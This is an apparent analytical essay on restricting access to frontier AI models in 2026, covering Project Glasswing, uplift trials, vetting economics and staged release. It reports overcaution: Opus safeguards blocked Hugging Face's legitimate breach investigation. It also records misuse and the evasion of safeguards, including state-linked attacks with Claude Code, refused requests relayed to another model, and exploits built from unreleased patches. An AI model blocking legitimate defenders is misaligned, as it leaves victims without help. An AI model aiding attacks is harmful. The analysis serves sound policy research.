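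On 30 April, Altman said that OpenAI would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only "to critical cyber defenders" at first. Applicants had to describe their credentials and how they planned to use it, according to AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. OpenAI also later delayed its Astra model. OpenAI could have embarrassed Anthropic and won its customers by selling freely if Altman had thought the danger was invented. Its decision not to is some evidence that the danger was real, though OpenAI may also have feared blame for an attack or copied a sales technique that worked.

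Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that in June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. So Anthropic had no lasting monopoly on this ability. But the existence of a similar model doesn't make either one harmless. OpenAI's model would have undermined the restriction on Mythos only if OpenAI had offered it to everyone.

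The leaked draft from March is some evidence against Altman's charge because it predates the dispute. It doesn't refute the charge, since companies write announcements to impress customers. Most likely, Anthropic believed in the danger and also enjoyed the publicity.

### What profit does to a good reason

A locksmith who tells a householder that her lock is weak may be right, even though he would profit from selling her a new one. But she has less reason to trust his word than a friend's, so she should check the lock.

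Developers' warnings about dangerous models can be much less reliable when developers benefit from giving them. Suppose that 100 of 200 new models are dangerous and that developers warn about 90 of those. If developers gain nothing from false warnings, they might also warn about 5 harmless models, so 90 of the 95 warnings, or 95%, are true. If warnings bring publicity and hold back competitors, developers might warn about 45 harmless models, so only 90 of the 135 warnings, or 67%, are true. The dangerous models are equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second case the public needs more evidence before it accepts a restriction.

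Outside testing is the most direct way to supply that evidence. A restriction is also more credible if the company loses revenue by imposing it, though during a chip shortage it may lose very little. A developer that blocks attacks on software but allows rival coding tools is easier to believe than one whose safety rules also restrict its competitors.

By these standards, Anthropic's cyber restrictions are fairly well supported, since its main competitor adopted similar ones after mocking them. The limit on building frontier models is much harder to defend as a safety measure, because it restricts Anthropic's rivals while Anthropic continues the same work, and the company has admitted it doesn't know how severe the risk is.

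## Misuse: restricting many users to stop a few

Most people who want to use a frontier model mean no harm. A few want to steal, blackmail or kill, and a provider usually can't tell who they are. Stopping them means turning away, checking or slowing down many people who would have done nothing wrong.

### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power against an adult only "to prevent harm to others". His harm principle supports the following argument about AI.

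1. Society may restrict what adults do in order to prevent harm to others.
2. Some people would use a frontier model to harm others.
3. Restricting access would prevent some of that harm.
4. The harm it prevented would outweigh what the restriction cost people.
5. So society may restrict access.

The fourth premise is there because Mill thought harm to others was the only good reason to interfere, but not always a sufficient one. For example, a baker who sells better bread harms the baker next door, but Mill would have allowed him to keep selling it.

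Mill's harm principle is easiest to apply when a policeman stops one man from hitting another. With AI, the harm is only a risk. Mill allowed for "a definite risk of damage", but almost none of the people a restriction affects pose such a risk. If ten users in ten million are malicious, a provider that knows nothing about its users can put the chance that any one of them is dangerous at one in a million. The risk comes from the policy of serving everybody, and a schoolteacher who uses the model harmlessly has done nothing to create it. Unlike a drunk driver who loses his licence, she would lose access because of what a stranger might do.

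Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded who bought the poison, how much, and why.

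Hosted access with verified accounts and stored logs is close to Mill's register of poison sales, but open weights have no equivalent. However, a register mainly deters misuse and helps punish it afterwards, which is not enough for the worst harms.

### Who answers for what a user does

Ethical views differ on whether a developer shares the blame when someone uses its model for an attack. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare several views of who is responsible when AI agents break into computer systems. If users are like employers of their AI agents, they are responsible for whatever they could have foreseen the agents doing, and can't pass all the blame to the developer. Some consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would also hold the developer partly responsible if its model could cause serious harm. Others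 would blame the developer only if it was careless or built the model to do harm.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi assigns responsibility most broadly. He holds that everyone who helped cause a harm is by default fully responsible for it, whether or not they meant it. This prevents anyone in a long supply chain from avoiding responsibility by blaming someone else. But it also makes the company that supplied the electricity for a ransomware attack responsible by default, so who is ultimately held responsible depends almost entirely on which excuses override the default.

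Happe and colleagues suggest that a developer's best excuse is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They imagine a developer who builds a security agent with good safeguards. Later, someone replaces the model inside it with a newer one that can get around those safeguards. If the developer could not have anticipated this, it seems wrong to blame them. A company that has tested its own model and found it can break into networks does not have this excuse.

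Foreseeing that some customer will do harm is different from foreseeing that a particular customer will. A car maker knows that somebody will kill a pedestrian with one of its cars next year, and few people blame it for that. A dealer who sells a car to a man who has just said he will run over his wife is an accomplice. AI providers are in the car maker's position for most requests, but they move closer to the dealer's when a classifier repeatedly flags the same user.

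Even if an attacker deserves all the blame for misusing a model, a provider that could easily have stopped him had a good reason to do so. Similarly, someone who keeps a spare key under the doormat should move it, even though a burglar who used it would be to blame for the break-in.

Refusals can do harm too. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the break-in, but Opus's cyber safeguards blocked the work and the company had to use an open model. Many philosophers think that failing to help is less serious than doing harm, which gives Anthropic some defence. But a provider that takes credit for the attacks its safeguards prevent should also count the victims those safeguards leave without help.

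### Gun owners and the vulnerable world

*Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (Huemer, 2003) argues against restricting many people to stop a few. The philosopher Michael Huemer starts from a presumption of liberty, under which people have a right to do what they want unless it harms others or puts them at unacceptable risk. He argues that the vast majority of gun owners do neither, and that the right to own a gun is weighty because people use guns to defend themselves.

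Huemer supports this with a story. A killer enters a bedroom, and his victim reaches for a gun beside the bed. Another person grabs the gun and runs away with it, and the killer stabs the victim. Huemer thinks the person who took the gun did something comparable to murder without touching anyone, and that a government does something similar when it disarms people who would have saved themselves. In his view, a government may still do this, but only if the benefits are many times greater than the harm. He would therefore oppose a ban that would save 1,000 people but lead to the deaths of 900 who would have defended themselves, although someone who only counted lives would support it.

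Part of this argument carries over to AI, since the share of dangerous users is probably tiny and Hugging Face was in much the same position as the man reaching for his gun. But the story is about taking something from a person who already has it, so it is a stronger argument against a government banning a model than against a company declining to sell one. Unlike a gun, a hosted model can also refuse to plan an attack and still help the same customer with everything else.

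David Wroe's *Balance of terror*, published in Open Forum, uses guns to argue the opposite. It compares wide access to frontier models to giving 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones win. Wroe is replying to Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued that a balance of power would keep people safe, and he points out that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. That exception weakens Zuckerberg's argument, because a virus can spread however many well-meaning people have the same model as the person who released it.

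Huemer's argument works partly because a man with a rifle can kill only so many people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if there were no such limit. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and cities could not survive for long.

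Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become much better at preventive policing and global governance. He discusses constant monitoring of everyone as one way to achieve this, and acknowledges how badly that could go. If his hypothesis is right, the innocence of nearly everyone would not be an argument against monitoring them.

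Huemer and Bostrom disagree less about principles than they seem to. Huemer accepts that high enough stakes override rights, and Bostrom does not say that anyone has invented a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Which one is the better guide to a particular model depends mostly on how much damage one bad user could do with it and how much of that damage the user could have done without it.

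### Marginal risk

The risk that access adds is called the marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it for open weights as the additional risk to society compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point. In the paper's six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions.

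They applied this to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that find flaws in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image generator to depict a particular woman and run it on a laptop or even a phone. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. Those six had not shown how much the models added to the dangers, though the dangers may still be real.

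In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said they had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than existing tools did. They preferred to act against misuse, for instance by cracking down on sites that spread fake sexual images. Their reading of the evidence was reasonable in 2024, but the judgement about software flaws rested on an assumption, stated by Kapoor and colleagues, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

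The result of a risk assessment can depend on its reference point. When the American company Reflection released the weights of its Beam model in November 2026, it rated the risk as "Limited" in all four of its categories of serious harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines this as no material increase in danger compared with similar open models. A long series of releases could pass that test and still add up to a large change. If each new model made attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases attackers would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as what people could do with the tools of 2023, would reveal the trend.

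Comparing similar models is still the right approach for a company deciding what its own refusal would achieve. On a test of practical molecular biology, Beam got 48.5% of questions fully right, against a reference score of 33% for human experts, yet it ranked only eighth of 13 open models. A closed provider that refused to answer such questions would therefore prevent very little. However, answering questions differs from doing experiments, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

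### How much models add in biology

The best way to measure what a model adds is a trial in which some people get the model and others get only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers.

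Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better along the way, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

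Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks and found that wrong ingredients and methods helped explain this result. Some people had taken it as proof that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. In one task, 60 members of the AI group got as far as ordering materials, and 12 (20%) succeeded. But 31 of the 60 had gone into their last attempt with the wrong ingredients or method, often after bad advice from the models. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of these mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

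*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Novices had up to 13 hours for difficult problems. Nearly 90% said safeguards gave them little trouble. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the longer programming tasks.

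Amazon's researchers asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these thresholds, and biology showed the least improvement. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

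These results are hard to combine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend heavily on who takes part, for how long, and on which tasks. Nearly all of the trials studied novices, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. The evidence seems good enough to say that the models of 2025 did not enable beginners to make viruses, but it is much less informative about what a biology graduate could do with a model from late 2026.

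### How much models add to cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the situation changed within a year. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial commissioned by the British government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people without expert hacking skills attempted cyber challenges. AI made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges even with its help.

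By June 2026 RAND had reached a different conclusion about newer systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human performance and found that the agents available in April gave far more people access to offensive cyber skills, including people without special expertise. The beginners in the earlier trial had to understand and use the AI's advice, whereas an agent can do much of the work itself.

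Models are improving so quickly that any trial soon goes out of date. In February 2026, AISI, the institute that commissioned RAND's trial, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase per year. The first Mythos model and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the ratings are Anthropic's own.

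Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, including one in which criminals took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Apart from one case of distillation, all of this misuse involved Claude models below the Fable and Mythos class. This is probably partly because the safeguards on Fable work and partly because criminals don't need Fable. To the extent that they don't need it, restricting it prevents less misuse than it seems to.

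In the biology cases, it is hard even to tell who is malicious. Anthropic banned working scientists in five cases, including one over a plan to make a virus spread more easily, and says it does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and the scientists themselves may not know which. The restrictions had mixed results. One platform, which gave researchers covert access to Claude, passed refused requests on to a competitor's model. In another case, the classifiers limited a researcher's work on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which is at least a partial success.

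### What vetting is worth

In a hypothetical case, a model has 10 million users, 10 of them malicious, and access raises each malicious user's chance of causing $10 billion of damage by 1 percentage point. The expected harm from access is then 10 × 1% × $10 billion = $1 billion, or $100 per user. Shutting everyone out therefore produces a net benefit only if access is worth less than $100 to the average user.

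Now suppose the provider can vet people, and its checks stop 80% of the malicious users but wrongly exclude 5% of the others. The checks prevent $800 million of expected harm and exclude 500,000 harmless people, so they do more good than harm as long as access is worth less than $1,600 to each of those people.

| Policy | Expected harm prevented | Harmless people excluded | Pays if access is worth less than |
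|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone | $1 billion | 10 million | $100 each |
| Vet users | $800 million | 500,000 | $1,600 each |
| Go from vetting to excluding everyone | $200 million more | 9.5 million more | $21 each |

If a provider can vet its users, excluding everyone instead would prevent only another $200 million of harm, as the last row shows, and would deny access to 9.5 million more people. That is worthwhile only if access is worth less than about $21 to each of them.

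Vetting at $20 a user would cost $200 million and lower the threshold from $1,600 to $1,200. The 1% must also measure only what the model adds to attackers' other options. If it compares the model with a search engine, but half of the blocked attackers could do the same damage with an open model, the checks prevent only $400 million of harm and the threshold falls from $1,600 to $800, before counting the cost of vetting. Delaying general access until defenders have fixed the worst weaknesses could lower the 1% for everybody.

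A filter on a few subjects does much better than either policy. Suppose it stops the same attackers but wrongly blocks 500,000 people from some biology or cyber requests, while leaving them the rest of the model. If each loses $50 of value, the filter costs users $25 million and prevents $800 million of harm. That 32 to 1 ratio would satisfy even Huemer's demand that benefits be many times greater than the harm. This is the strongest argument for the kind of restriction that Anthropic put on Fable, provided that the filter stops the attackers.

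### Objections to deciding by the sum

Nobody knows the figures, but the laboratory trial gives some idea of how much this uncertainty matters. If a malicious beginner has a 2% chance of success without AI, the central estimate of 1.42 implies a 2.84% chance with it. Vetting would then be worthwhile if it cost no more than about $1,300 per excluded person, a limit that rises to about $5,200 at the upper estimate of 2.62. At the lower estimate of 0.74, the model reduces the attacker's chance of success, so there is no harm to prevent. These ratios also describe one laboratory task with 2025 models, not an entire attack. A calculation with such a wide range of results may reflect little more than the opinions of the person doing it. It may also leave out some of the worst dangers, a problem that needs arguments about precaution.

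Another objection is that the sum treats gains and losses to different people as if they all belonged to one person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that we must be able to justify a rule to each individual it affects. If a life counts as $10 million, expected harm of $1 billion is equal to 100 deaths. Spread over 8 billion people, that is a risk of one in 80 million each, whereas every excluded user certainly loses something. Before any attack, then, the excluded user has the stronger complaint. After an attack, it seems absurd to defend the lack of restrictions to a dead woman's family by saying that each subscriber would have lost $1,600. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the rule from before or after the attack, and the arithmetic doesn't settle this.

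Averages also don't show who is excluded. A check that asks for an employer and an institutional address will pass most people at large companies and reject a self-taught researcher in Lagos. If value is measured by what people are willing to pay, a poor clinic's access counts for less than a rich gambler's. The sum also leaves out third parties, such as people who use software that an excluded programmer would have repaired. And a credentials check might have approved many of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases.

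These are good reasons not to decide whether a restriction is justified by the sum alone. The sum is still useful for choosing between restrictions, because several of the unknown figures matter less in a comparison. If two policies stop the same attackers, the one that excludes fewer people is better, however much damage an attack would do.

### Restriction for the user's own good

Mill's principle rules out paternalism, which means restricting adults for their own good. His two reasons still seem persuasive. Adults usually know more about their own lives than officials do, and choosing for oneself is part of living well even when the choice is poor. He allowed one kind of exception. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only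 dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

A chatbot that gives a suicidal man a helpline number instead of a method is like a passer-by who pulls him back from a ledge. People in a crisis often want something they would reject a week later. But closing his account would be much harder to defend, since he may need the model for his job or find it a comfort. An adult who merely spends too many evenings talking to a chatbot should get a warning at most.

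Mill excluded children from his principle. They are still learning to judge consequences, they have less experience with manipulation, and a bad decision at 13 can close off choices they would want at 30. Parents and the law already decide many things for them. So a restriction that would be insulting to an adult can be reasonable for a child, even if it prevents no harm to anyone else.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is the best-known example. Parents had sued the company, including a Florida mother who blamed its chatbots for her 14-year-old son's suicide. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended the chats by 25 November and offered a feature for making interactive stories instead. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its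 founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. That month OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to give people who seemed to be under 18 a version with more protections.

Character.AI's decision had nothing to do with a shortage of computers, so it would be wrong under the strong claim that only capacity may limit access. Few people would condemn it, but there are fair objections to how broad it was. A 17-year-old practising French with a chatbot playing a waiter lost the same access as a 13-year-old in love with a chatbot. Lonely teenagers may also move to apps with fewer protections, just as the blocked virologists moved to another model.

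Age limits affect adults too, because a provider has to find out which users are children. Suppose a service has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are under 18, and its software detects 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of the people restricted would be adults. Those adults can usually regain access by showing an identity document or a photograph of their face, which is a small burden for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet but a larger one for someone who has been telling the chatbot about an illness or an affair. A provider that demands proof of age should delete the documents and photographs as soon as it has checked them.

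## Staged release and head starts for defenders

A provider that can't tell attackers from its other users may still be able to make attacks harder before it lets everyone in. If a new model can find weak points in hospital software, the provider can first give it to the people who maintain that software, then release it to everyone else once the weak points are fixed. Users lose much less from a delay than from a permanent ban, but the delay prevents lasting harm only if someone uses it to make those repairs.

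### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published a version with 124 million weights straight away, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the full release.

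OpenAI hoped that researchers would use the time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, and it shared larger versions with a few universities. But in August two recent Brown University graduates trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could then get something close to the withheld version more than two months before OpenAI released it.

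When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. The copy from Brown had been online for weeks without causing a wave of fake news, which makes it more likely that the model was never very dangerous. The delay had also given defenders little to do, because a software patch can't stop people from believing fake news. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

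A developer that wants to justify a delay therefore has to show more than that its model is dangerous.

1. The model would help attackers exploit weaknesses that defenders could repair, given time.
2. Attackers will not get a similar ability elsewhere before defenders have made those repairs.
3. Defenders will use the time, and will repair enough to matter.
4. The harm this prevents outweighs what everyone else loses by waiting.
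5. So the developer may withhold the model for that time.

Software fits this argument much better than fake news does, because a programmer who knows about a flaw can usually remove it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It argued that the software industry needed time to prepare. In one of Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181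 times.

Willison, a programmer who does not work for Anthropic, knew that a warning like this is good publicity but still thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. He had evidence from outside the company. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly rubbish to mostly real. Willison also checked the public records of the OpenBSD operating system and found the fix for one flaw that Anthropic had described. The surrounding code was 27 years old.

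Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

The White House had opposed an earlier plan to admit about 70 more organisations. On 2 June, after working with the government for several weeks, Anthropic added about 150, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to start with them, because a few hundred programmers at such organisations can protect most internet users. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands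 of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 need them, the 200 or so partners made up 0.1% of that group.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to the public. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the company had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise. The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class, and people who wanted its full cyber abilities still had to apply.

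OpenAI chose this narrower kind of delay from the start for its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. People who did not need those abilities would therefore not have to wait for the rest of the model.

In October Anthropic said that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based these figures on a survey of some of its partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times as high.

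It also divided its programme for vetted security teams into three levels. Teams at the lowest level get help with defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle level adds authorised break-in tests, and a few organisations at the highest level get a version with the fewest safeguards. On one set of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all of them for ordinary users, 46 for teams at the lowest level and none for teams at the middle level, where the model completed 34.

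### How many flaws were repaired

A known flaw remains until someone fixes it. The partners rarely publish the fixes they make to their own products, so outsiders can count only fixes to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that some patches appear without any public notice. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

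The argument resumed in November, when the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws, with only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this "a staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November, the record gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.

A rate of 217 in 37,966, or 0.6%, is too harsh because it counts flaws that maintainers had never heard about and so couldn't fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, found that Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had published fixes for 629 of those flaws, or 12%, including many that the record did not mark as fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small flaw-finding service of its own, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability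 data and ends its article with an advertisement.

The most comparable figure for May comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which counted 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%. So the share that maintainers had repaired doubled in about five months. But the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had visibly repaired tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Many reports also waste maintainers' time. The lead developer of curl spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and was left with one, of low severity, according to KIberblick. Checking findings carefully before reporting them helps a great deal. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

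VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could equally mean that giving defenders a head start worked. Maintainers usually fix a flaw before it enters the public catalogue, and attackers may not bother with one that careful users have already patched.

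Publishing a fix, though, shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave an open model, GLM 5.3, patches for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the patches and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to count the time it takes users to install a fix as well as the time it takes a programmer to write one.

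The record supports the decision to start with big organisations such as Mozilla, which repaired its software quickly because it employs people to do so. Open-source projects were short of people rather than access to Mythos. Volunteers would have had no more free time if Anthropic had kept the model back for another six months. Paying maintainers and people who check reports would probably get more software repaired than a longer delay.

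### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction gives defenders no head start if attackers can get around it faster than defenders can. Commey models this worry mathematically. The model includes sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. It also includes opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, and scattered defenders, who mostly lack the sophisticated attackers' illicit routes.

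The developer can choose among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the model hosted or limits it to approved users. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model immediately and publishes the weights later. It can also publish the weights on the first day, either with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove, or with very few restrictions. Anthropic's release of Mythos does not quite match any of these, because the company followed its defender-first window with hosted access and never published the weights.

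While a restriction lasts, defenders and sophisticated attackers both look for a substitute. Each group finds one at a constant rate, so its chance of success next week is the same however long it has already searched. In Commey's baseline, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait 1/0.95, or 1.05, years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years on average. A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for separate routes. For example, attackers would have a total rate of 0.95 if their rates were 0.25 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and 0.40 for a rival's release.

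Commey then adds up the time that each group can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less. If a group finds substitutes at rate r and the discount rate is p, the total is r/(p(r + p)). At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, this is about 2.1 years for attackers and 1.9 for defenders. Because the total always rises with r, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

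Releasing a model can help defenders more than attackers if attackers are more likely to have a substitute for it. A year into a restriction, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway. If the developer had released the model at the start, it would have made a difference to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

This does not show that release is better. A model may be far more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to attackers' abilities because the model is five times as useful to them. Opportunistic attackers may never find a substitute, so nearly all the harm they could do with the model counts as marginal risk of release. Published weights also can't be recalled, and Commey counts this against both kinds of open release.

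### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window succeeds, in this model, if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and t the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

(m/(m + s)) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

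The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that deployment comes before substitution if there is no time limit. The expression in the other brackets is the chance that at least one happens before the window closes.

Commey's baseline rates are m = 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average, and s = 0.95. For a one-year window, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the other factor is 0.97, so the head start works with a probability of about 0.70. A longer window would add almost nothing, because the probability can't exceed 0.72 however long the window is.

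Now suppose defenders need two years on average, so m is 0.5, and attackers need only three months, so s is 4. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11, and a one-year window succeeds with probability of about 0.11. Holding the model back for ten years would not help, but halving the defenders' deployment time would raise the probability to about 0.20.

A short window can fail for a different reason. Glasswing launched 63 days before the public release of Fable 5, and at the baseline rates, a window of that length has only about a 0.32 probability of success. That would have been a poor result if Anthropic had released Mythos's full abilities in June, but the company's filters on cyber requests kept much of the window open.

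The formula also treats protection as a single event, although one hospital may install an update that another never installs. Commey uses a separate figure for the share of those exposed that the chosen defenders cover. A window that works for 200 well-staffed organisations may do little for a town council.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares the policies by adding up their benefits, harms and one-off losses. The scores have no natural unit, so only their order and the gaps between them matter. At the baseline, the defender-first window has the highest score by a small margin.

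| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of 2,048 parameter sets in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

With the baseline values, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating this result as a recommendation. The baseline values are all illustrative guesses, so Commey also varied 13 of them, testing 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards was most often the best option.

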